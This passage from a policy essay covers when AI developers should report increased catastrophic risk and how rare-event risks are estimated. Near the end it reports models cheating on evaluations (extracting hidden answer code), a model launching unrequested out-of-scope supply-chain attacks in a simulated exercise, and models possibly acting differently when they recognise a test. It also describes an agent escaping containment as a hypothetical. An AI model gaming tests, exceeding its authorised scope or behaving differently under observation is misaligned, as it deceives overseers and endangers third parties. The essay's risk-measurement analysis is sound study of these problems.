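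There is a good case for measuring marginal risk, because a developer controls only its own model. If one company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the total risk rises, and a duty based on the total would make every other developer file a report about a product it knows little about. A regulator would also want to know whose model to act on. Koessler and her co-authors generally prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. Anthropic similarly explains its move away from promises about absolute risk by saying that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers.

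A difference in risk can also be easier to measure than the absolute level. *MARIA* (2025) makes this argument for organisations that replace an existing process with an AI system. They often can't establish how risky either one is, but they can still compare the two. Similarly, a tester can find that a new model helps with twice as many laboratory steps as an old one without knowing how many people want to build a weapon.

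A developer can miss an increase in risk if its baseline includes other companies' new models. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 in 10,000 with existing tools. Two developers release equally capable models in the same week, and either model on its own would raise the chance to 3 in 10,000. An attacker needs only one of them, so the chance with both is still 3 in 10,000. Each developer compares the world with its model to the world without it, finds no difference because the other model is available, and reports no increase, even though the total risk has tripled.

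Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Every mine owner can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold each owner liable.

They also doubt that a second dangerous model adds no risk. It would add no misuse risk only if attackers knew about the first model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths. The risk of accidents, meanwhile, grows with the number of people exposed. And if two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, having both roughly doubles the chance that at least one does. The developer also needs to know the capabilities and safeguards of its rival's model, which companies often keep confidential. Commercial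 pressure makes a developer more likely to err in its own favour.

A developer's marginal risk can be small even when the total risk is very large. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argues that, with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should naively be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter replied with a deliberately pessimistic example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The total risk is then about 89%. With only two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The blogger conceded that his estimate was too simple. But the correction strengthens his complaint, because the third developer could accurately report a small marginal risk even though disaster is very likely.

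So a drafter shouldn't let rivals' models remove a developer's duty to report. The developer should compare its model's risk with a baseline that leaves out rivals' current models, and explain in the report how much of the risk would exist anyway, so that a regulator can consider this when deciding what to do. This adds little more than some duplicated paperwork for the developer, whereas a duty based only on marginal risk can fail to produce any report while total risk rises. Anthropic's Risk Reports already assess both overall and marginal risk, as GovAI notes, and California already doesn't let a developer cite a rival's chatbot as a public source.

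### A higher risk or a better estimate

An estimate can rise because the danger has grown or, as may be true in the opening case, because the developer has learned that it was always greater. To separate the two, the developer can use what it knows now to estimate the risk at the earlier date again:

- Correction = the earlier level as the developer now understands it, minus the earlier level as published
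- Real change = the current level, minus the earlier level as the developer now understands it

Suppose the developer published a risk of 1 in 10,000 at release. The new test shows that the figure should have been 3 in 10,000. Since then the number of users has doubled, and the developer thinks this has doubled the risk to 6 in 10,000. The estimate has risen by 5 in 10,000, of which 2 are a correction to the original figure and 3 are a real increase in risk.

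A reporting duty should cover both real increases in risk and corrections to earlier estimates. A health official deciding how much vaccine to store needs to know that the risk is 6 in 10,000, whether it rose to that level or was previously underestimated. If the duty covered only real increases, a developer could avoid it by arguing that the risk had always been that high, and outsiders would rarely have the evidence to disagree. A duty limited to corrections would miss increases caused by growth in the number of users or the spread of a bypass.

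The developer should still report the two amounts separately, because they call for different responses. A correction casts doubt on other assessments that relied on the same short test, perhaps including those of other companies, while a real change in risk may continue.

The best argument against covering corrections is that doing so punishes diligence. A company that tests its models more thoroughly will find more mistakes in its old estimates and file more reports, while a careless rival files none and looks safer. Compulsory reassessments and the legal protection that Moran's bill would give to reports would both reduce the rival's advantage. Neither would remove it completely, because a company can always choose an easier test.

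The law has to define the baseline as the earlier risk level as the developer published it. If the developer may first revise its old figure from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 and then compare, the calculation leaves out the correction. In the opening case, where nothing else has changed, the developer would then report no increase at all.

Some corrections change only the estimate of past risk, as with the contractor traffic that Anthropic had run without biology classifiers. To cover such cases, the reporting duty has to apply to any large enough correction, even if the risk has since come back down.

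## Estimating the probability of events that have never happened

To report that a risk has risen, a developer needs estimates of both the old and new risk, but catastrophes are too rare for it to get either by counting. If the annual risk doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe falls only from 99% to 98%. Even a thousand years without a catastrophe would be less than three times as likely under the lower risk as under the doubled one.

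Developers therefore have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from events that happen more often, such as dangerous answers in tests, failures of single safeguards, and attacks that got partway. The errors in these estimates are often larger than the increase a developer might have to report.

### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose testers send a model n requests and it never gives a dangerous answer. If each request independently has a probability p of getting one, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

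(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean trials, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model 10 million times, that limit still allows 3,000 dangerous answers. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 3,000. To bring the limit down to one dangerous answer in 10 million uses, the developer would need 30 million clean trials.

The same reasoning applies to years without a catastrophe. It would take about 3,000 of them to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000. Three quiet years rule out only a yearly risk above 63%. (The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for such a small n, so this figure comes from the full equation.)

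A few observed failures don't make the estimate precise either. Ten failures in 10,000 trials give a 95% range of roughly 5 to 18 in 10,000. If the next model fails 15 times in the same test, its underlying failure rate may be the same.

These limits also assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones, that the trials are independent, and that testers recognise dangerous answers. Attackers undermine the first two assumptions because they look for requests that work, try again when one fails, and tell others when one succeeds. Dangerous answers therefore come in clusters.

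In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeating or rewording a harmful request raises the chance of a harmful answer. They sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, all far smaller than frontier models, without using any trick to get round the safety training. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer when they drew 10,000 answers to each.

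Another AI model then wrote 25 paraphrases of nearly every request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that Llama would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst paraphrase. A tester who tried the original wording 10,000 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

### Extrapolating from the worst requests

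A test can reveal more if testers record how close each request came to success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near-failures to forecast how the worst request will perform when a model has many more users than testers. Most of them worked at Anthropic. Their method has five steps:

1. For each test request, measure the probability p that the model gives the dangerous answer, instead of recording whether it did so once.
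2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. Among 1,000 requests, about one in 1,000 scores as high as the top request and about one in 100 as high as the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line that relates the scores to the logarithm of their rarity. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line for many kinds of data.
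5. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

Suppose that among 1,000 test requests, the tenth-worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the dangerous answer and the worst has a 1 in 100 chance. When requests are ten times rarer, ln p is halved, where p is the chance of getting the dangerous answer, so p rises to its square root. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will get the dangerous answer 10% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 32% of the time. The developer could forecast this even if the model never gave a dangerous answer during the test.

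To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts for four models from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the actual results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were that accurate 86% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and a low forecast gives false reassurance.

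The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a typical factor of 3,000 or more. The main tests measured the chance of getting one exact sentence of instructions. Many of these probabilities were therefore tiny, and even a large ratio could be a small absolute error. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues counted any answer containing a telltale keyword as a success. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

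A developer should consider all requests together, not only the worst one, because small chances add up across requests, as they do across scenarios in an exceedance probability. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%.

The method assumes that requests after release come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the test, and a popular product may need a forecast that covers a much larger multiple.

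Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst prompt's score for all eleven models they tested.

They explain that the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred. A better way of fitting the line would not solve this if the model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about the rare ones. Developers most need the forecast when someone discovers a new bypass, but a new bypass is this kind of prompt, so the forecast is likely to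 be least reliable then.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it so that its worst results lie close to the forecast line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They tested the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

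### Making rare answers common

Another approach is to study a version of the model that misbehaves more often. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make it more compliant and collected its answers. They then used importance sampling, weighting each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model gives it half the time. In 500 samples, the original has a 95% chance of never giving that answer, while the altered model gives it about 250 times. Each of those 250 gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. In their tests, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

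The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator who can only send requests can't use it. It also relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and the estimate will be too low if the judge misses some of them. The experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering. Applying the method to agents that work for hours, which can do more damage, would require further research.

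Researchers can now estimate the probability of many more kinds of model behaviour than they could in 2024. That year, Wu and Hilton studied how often artificial prompts would make a model that always picks its most likely token produce one particular token. They compared importance sampling with extrapolation from the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Jones and colleagues extended the problem to broader kinds of behaviour, and Angell and colleagues extended it to any answer that a judge can recognise as harmful.

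*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets much rarer outputs, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It splits a rare event into a series of levels and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion could be split into nine levels, each reached by one in ten of the cases that got to the level before. One of the paper's demonstrations uses a single-layer model, so the method is far from ready for frontier models.

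### Event trees and expert judgement

A dangerous answer is only one step towards a catastrophe. In an event tree, an analyst assigns a probability to each step of a threat scenario, then multiplies the probabilities to get the risk of the whole path.

The developer in the opening case, with its surprising biology test, might write down the following invented estimates:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
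| Groups that try to use the model for a biological attack | 2 per year |
| A group gets past the safeguards | 10% |
| It then produces a working agent | 5% |
| It releases the agent before anyone stops it | 20% |
| The release kills more than 50 people | 50% |

The product is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 per year. If the developer raises its estimate of the chance of producing an agent from 5% to 10% because of the new test, the yearly risk doubles to 1 in 500. The tree also shows which estimate changed, so a regulator can question that estimate rather than the total.

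Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. The 5% might be right as an average for all groups that try, but a group that can defeat the safeguards is probably more skilled than most. If the chance for such a group is 25%, the total is five times as high. The tree also has to include every serious path, because leaving one out gives it a probability of zero.

The uncertainties multiply too. If all five estimates were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the total would be off by a factor of 243. If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and the total would typically be off by a factor of about 12. Analysts usually have a computer draw a value from the plausible range for each step, multiply the values, and repeat this many thousands of times. This gives a range for the total instead of a single number.

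Experts have to supply the numbers for many steps. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates, see one another's anonymised answers and revise their own, often over several rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method to 1963 and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was using structured expert judgement by 1990. Some later versions give more weight to experts who have performed better. A developer can also ask forecasters to estimate the probability of the catastrophe itself, as Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did for biological attacks in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

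### SaferAI's numbers for AI-enabled cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by SaferAI, is one of the most detailed attempts to quantify risks from AI. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. In each model, the expected yearly damage depends on the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does.

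One scenario is a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms by criminal groups of about ten people, who also copy the victims' files. Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage without meaningful help from AI:

10 groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million per year

The 6.4% is a product of the probabilities of several steps. For example, they gave attackers who had got far enough a 90% chance of collecting the files they wanted and an 80% chance of encrypting systems so that the victim couldn't easily recover them. They estimated the damage from surveys of victims and reports by security firms, which often disagree. Estimates of the average ransom ranged from several hundred thousand dollars to several million, partly because the sources covered different companies.

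They then asked how the numbers would change if attackers had unrestricted access to AI systems that could solve certain cybersecurity test problems. Human experts answered for the ransomware scenario only. For all nine scenarios, they also used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the roles of five different experts. The simulated experts gave these estimates of yearly ransomware damage:

| AI available to attackers | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
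|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves every problem in the tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The high estimate for late 2025 is about 200 times the low one. Moving to much more capable AI nearly doubles the most likely estimate, but the new estimate is well within the late-2025 range. A regulator who looked only at the two ranges couldn't confidently say that the risk had risen.

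The comparison between the before and after estimates may be more certain than their ranges suggest. If an expert overestimates the number of criminal groups tenfold in both, the error cancels out in the ratio of the two estimates. A developer should therefore ask each expert for both estimates and calculate the increase for that expert before combining the results. This would not remove errors about how AI changes the number of groups.

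Whether AI appears to increase risk also depends on which summary is used. The most likely figure with late-2025 AI, $103 million, is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the baseline is a simple product of best guesses. When Murray and colleagues compared averages, which give more weight to very large losses, they found an increase in this scenario and in six of the other eight.

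In the remaining two scenarios, the estimated average damage fell when attackers got AI. The simulated experts' rationale was that existing tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also noticed that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than the baseline and lacked its long tail of very high values, which lowered the average. A developer could make the same mistake in a risk report. If it replaces a wide range with a narrow one, its estimate of expected harm can fall even though its best guess is unchanged and the actual risk has not fallen.

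Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, of whom nine took part, and each was asked for 50 estimates per round. The human experts disagreed widely, especially about quantities with no natural maximum, such as the number of attackers. One expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts' probabilities for single steps were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in the total was sometimes more than ten times as large with the humans' estimates as with the simulated experts'.

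Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their models leave out AI developers' safeguards and any improvement in the victims' defences. They also suspect that experts who estimate an average can't properly account for rare, extreme losses, and suggest modelling these separately. This is a serious gap for estimating catastrophic risk, which depends mainly on those extreme losses. Still, a critic can object to a particular number in the models, such as the 200 attacks per group.

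### Learning from accidents that stopped partway

Nuclear engineers face the same shortage of accidents, so they also learn from near misses. A precursor is an event that completed part of the path to a catastrophe. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme in which analysts estimate how likely each serious fault at a power plant was to lead to reactor core damage, given what had already gone wrong. For a fault that persisted, they calculate how much it added to the chance of core damage during that period. The commission counts an event as a precursor if either figure is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

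In 2002, for example, inspectors found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Only a thin inner lining held back the cooling water. There was no accident, but the commission's analysts later estimated that the plant's problems had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage.

The calculation for an AI system could work in the same way. Suppose a developer has estimated these yearly odds for one path to a catastrophe:

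- an agent gets out of its test environment: 1 in 100;
- it then obtains passwords for an outside system: 1 in 10;
- nobody notices in time to stop it: 1 in 20;
- it causes mass harm: 1 in 50.

The whole path has a probability of 1 in a million per year. Suppose an agent gets out and obtains the passwords, but an engineer notices and shuts it down. The two remaining steps had a combined chance of 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 1,000, so the incident would be a significant precursor on the nuclear commission's scale.

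The event also casts doubt on the first two estimates. The developer had expected both steps to happen together once in a thousand years, and they have happened already. The original probability was probably too low, although the developer may have been unlucky. A developer should therefore revise its estimate of yearly risk as well as assess the single event.

Precursors can reveal a trend long before a catastrophe does. If a company has two precursors this year and six next year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, their combined probability rises from 2 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000. Chance could still explain the rise, because if the true rate had stayed the same, six or more of the eight events would fall in the second year about one time in seven. A regulator would also need to know whether the company has improved its monitoring or is running more agents, since either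 can raise the count.

AI developers can't yet estimate these probabilities as well as nuclear analysts, who have detailed models of each plant and decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has similar data on how often staff notice a misbehaving agent in time. Safeguards may also fail together, since an agent capable of escaping containment may also be able to hide from the staff monitoring it.

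Precursor analysis is still a good basis for reporting near misses, which Moran's bill and the EU's Code of Practice both cover but don't grade. A developer could be required to state which barriers failed, which held, and how likely those that held were to fail. Nuclear regulators separately limit how much a planned change may add to a plant's risk, but precursor analysis needs only an honest account of what went wrong, so it can be used when no change is planned.

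### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every method so far produces an estimate that is right only if the reasoning behind it is right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) argued that for very small risks, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning can matter more than the estimate. The paper divided these mistakes into wrong theories, models that leave out something important, and calculation errors.

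The total risk has two parts:

Total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a developer calculates a catastrophic risk of 1 in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and in that case the risk would be 1%:

Total risk = (0.999 × 0.000001) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011, or 11 in a million

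About ten of the 11 in a million come from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. Further work on the original calculation can't bring the total below ten in a million. The developer can get below that only by making a flaw less likely, for instance by having outsiders check the argument, or by adding safeguards that would still work if the argument failed.

A second argument can also help. If it independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in a million. But two arguments about the same model often share an assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers, and both fail if that assumption is false.

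A developer's past record gives some indication of how likely its safety argument is to be flawed. This partly answers the objection that the figures for flaws are even more speculative than the original estimate. The developer can't know that the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000 and not 1 in 100,000, but if two of its last twenty safety assessments needed a major correction, it can't credibly claim that only one in 1,000 is seriously flawed. For the risk if the argument is flawed, the natural figure is the one the developer would have given before making the argument.

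In the example, doubling the calculated risk from 1 to 2 in a million raises the total from 11 to about 12 in a million, or 9%. This increase is real but small compared with what the developer doesn't know. A rule that required a report whenever the calculated risk rose by 20% would here require one when the total rose by less than 2%.

Doubts about the argument can matter far more. If the developer discovers a weakness that raises the chance of a serious flaw from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the total risk rises about ninefold, from roughly 11 in a million to 101 in a million, even though the calculated figure is still 1 in a million. If the developer finds that the argument is definitely flawed, the risk is 1%, around 900 times the original total. Neither change would have to be reported under a duty based only on the calculated figure, so a developer that reports a very small probability should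 also have to report any discovery that makes its reasoning much less trustworthy.

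## Turning evaluation results into a change in estimated risk

The event tree for the opening case used the assumption that the surprising biology test result doubled a group's estimated chance of producing a working agent, from 5% to 10%. No test measures that chance directly. The developer has to infer from a test score what the model can do, then how much the model helps people who use it (its uplift), and finally how much that help raises the probability of harm.

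### Where the inference can break

A score can overstate a capability if the model saw the questions in training or found a way to cheat. It can understate the capability if the model refused to answer, had too little computing power, or lacked tools that its users will have. Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything a model can do, and weak elicitation can hide a great deal of ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gave gpt-oss, an open-weight model, extra training to bring out its biological abilities. The model then beat a baseline set by human experts on a set of questions it had at first mostly refused to answer.

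A capable model doesn't always help its user do more. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. The model also adds nothing to what the user can do if a search engine would have given the same help.

Uplift, in turn, raises the risk only if some of the people who gain the ability would use it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated this last step for lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. He supposed that AI enables another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers plan. In his model, the number of people who could engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, partly because most of the newly capable people aren't trained biologists and he judges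 them less likely to try.

His 90% ranges for the two probabilities are 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%, so they overlap. Eleven experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. None of these estimates account for new safeguards.

### How far one result moves the estimate

Suppose the developer in the opening case thought, before the new test, that there was a 10% chance that its model gives attackers serious uplift. If it does, the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. If it doesn't, the risk is 1 in 100,000. (All these numbers are invented.) The developer's overall estimate is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

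Risk before the test = 0.10 × 0.001 + 0.90 × 0.00001 ≈ 1.1 in 10,000

The test is imperfect. A model that gives serious uplift gets a positive result 80% of the time, and a model that doesn't still gets one 20% of the time. Imagine 1,000 models like this one. Of the 100 that give serious uplift, 80 test positive. Of the 900 that don't, 180 test positive. So a positive result means that the model is one of 260, of which 80 give serious uplift:

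Probability of uplift after a positive result = 80 ÷ (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

Risk after a positive result = 0.308 × 0.001 + 0.692 × 0.00001 ≈ 3.1 in 10,000

The estimated risk has nearly tripled, about the increase assumed in the earlier two-scenario example, yet the model still probably doesn't give serious uplift. A developer could truthfully report either finding, but a regulator who read only that the model probably gives no serious uplift would miss the increase in risk.

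The size of the change depends on how much more often a positive result comes from a dangerous model than from a harmless one. Here are four tests, all starting from the same estimate of 1.1 in 10,000:

| Test | Positive if the model gives uplift | Positive if it doesn't | Risk after a positive result (per 10,000) | Risk after a negative result (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20% | 3.1 | 0.37 |
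| Weaker | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Very easy | 99% | 90% | 1.2 | 0.21 |
| Very hard | 30% | 1% | 7.7 | 0.82 |

A positive result on the weaker test raises the estimate by about 40% instead of nearly tripling it. A very easy test is informative mainly when the model fails, and a very hard one mainly when it passes.

The size of the increase also depends on the developer's earlier estimate. If it had put the chance of serious uplift at 50% before the original test, a positive result would raise its risk estimate from about 5 to 8 in 10,000, a rise of less than 60%. A duty to report any doubling would then not apply to this developer, though it would apply to one that had been complacent. This difference is less unfair if the more worried developer had already published its higher estimate.

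The 80% and the 20% are hard to establish. A developer can estimate the 20% by running the test on older models it is confident are harmless. Measuring the 80% the same way would require several models known to be dangerous, so in practice the developer has to ask experts. It should report both figures so that a regulator who disagrees with one can redo the calculation.

### What experts expected a test result to mean

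Williams and colleagues asked experts to estimate risk directly from a test result. 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity first gave a median probability of 0.3% that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% when they were asked to assume that, by early 2026, an AI system had matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. 22 superforecasters gave similar answers.

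Most of the participants didn't expect AI to reach that result until after 2030. Williams and colleagues checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

A regulator who concluded that the risk rose fivefold that April could be wrong, because the experts had judged what the result would mean while they thought it was years away. On learning that a model had already achieved it, they might reasonably decide that the test was less demanding than they had believed, and not that an epidemic was five times as likely. There is some evidence that forecasters reacted this way. Some months later, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, whose median was again 0.3%. The comparison is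 loose, because the panel was different and some members may not have known about o3's result.

Safeguards made almost as much difference as capabilities in the 2025 study. When the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median estimate rose to 1.25%. They then assumed that developers kept the weights of frontier models private and protected the models against bypasses, and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. With these safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. A developer can't claim all of that reduction in its own report because it doesn't control whether DNA companies screen orders.

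### What novices achieved in a laboratory

The research nonprofit Active Site measured AI's effect on novices while forecasters were estimating it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that model the process of building a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, which included o3, ran without safety classifiers.

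Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The novices in the AI group did no better even though they had access to a model that had matched the best virologists on a written test. The median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues had predicted 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group.

This is partly because experts write the test questions in technical language, while novices have to work out what to ask. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better than text does.

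The trial was also too small to be conclusive, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Suppose a developer counts a doubling of the odds as serious uplift and starts from the same 10% probability of serious uplift as before. A model with that effect would produce a null result about 64% of the time, and a model with no effect would produce one about 95% of the time. The null result therefore lowers the developer's probability only from 10% to about 7%.

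The rest of the data points to a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, which pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools and more practised users could all produce better results.

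The forecasts also had a broader scope than the trial. The trial measured uplift to novices who had a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks, while the forecasts covered every way humans might cause an epidemic, including accidents and attacks by trained scientists, who can make better use of a model's advice. A developer could accept both results and conclude that its model adds risk mainly by helping people who already have some skill.

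When Parry and colleagues told their forecasters about the trial, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to suppose that a later trial found that 25% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those with only the internet, the forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.7%. In these forecasters' judgement, a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk from the original 0.3%, so a developer that reported the percentage increase from its uplift study as the increase in risk would overstate the danger.

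### One model, three scores

The way testers score a result can matter more than the result itself. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in the working time of a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on what it did with those attempts:

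| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can measure |

Suppose an earlier model had a time horizon of 10 hours and the developer had to report any doubling. The developer would have nothing to report under METR's usual method, but would have to report under either of the other two. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the newer model wouldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's text, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

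These numbers would justify a report that the test had stopped giving reliable results, if the developer's case for releasing the model depended on those results. Under the EU's Code of Practice, this loss of reliability would be a ground for updating the Model Report. None of the numbers would justify a report that the risk had risen.

The cheating is also evidence of capability. A model that breaks into the scoring system has failed the assigned task but shown some skill at breaking into systems, and a cyber assessment that records only "failure" discards that evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in cyber tests, and all five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs according to The Decoder.

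### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested what the model would do without being asked. In a simulated security exercise, the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise's scope in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

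The rate is more than four times the earlier model's, but the risk isn't necessarily more than four times as high. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the test measured how the model tends to behave without them. The rate also depended on the instructions. When AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra completed attacks only occasionally. It often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval.

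In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time, according to figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both sets of results could be right if Astra respects clear limits better than Sol does but goes further when limits are ambiguous. If a developer reported only its own figures, a regulator would get the impression that the risk had fallen.

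Whether AISI's result justifies a report depends on what the developer had claimed. If it had claimed that its agents stay within the scope of their task, the result contradicts that claim and the developer should report it, even though nobody can say how much the yearly risk has changed. If it had claimed only that classifiers block such attacks, the result doesn't contradict the claim, but the developer should still disclose it because the classifiers now have more attacks to stop.

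### Models that recognise a test

AISI considers the main limitation of its result to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior in response. This could skew the result in either direction, since a model might attack more freely because it thinks no real system is at stake, or hold back because it thinks someone is grading it. From the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that it was "possible" that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

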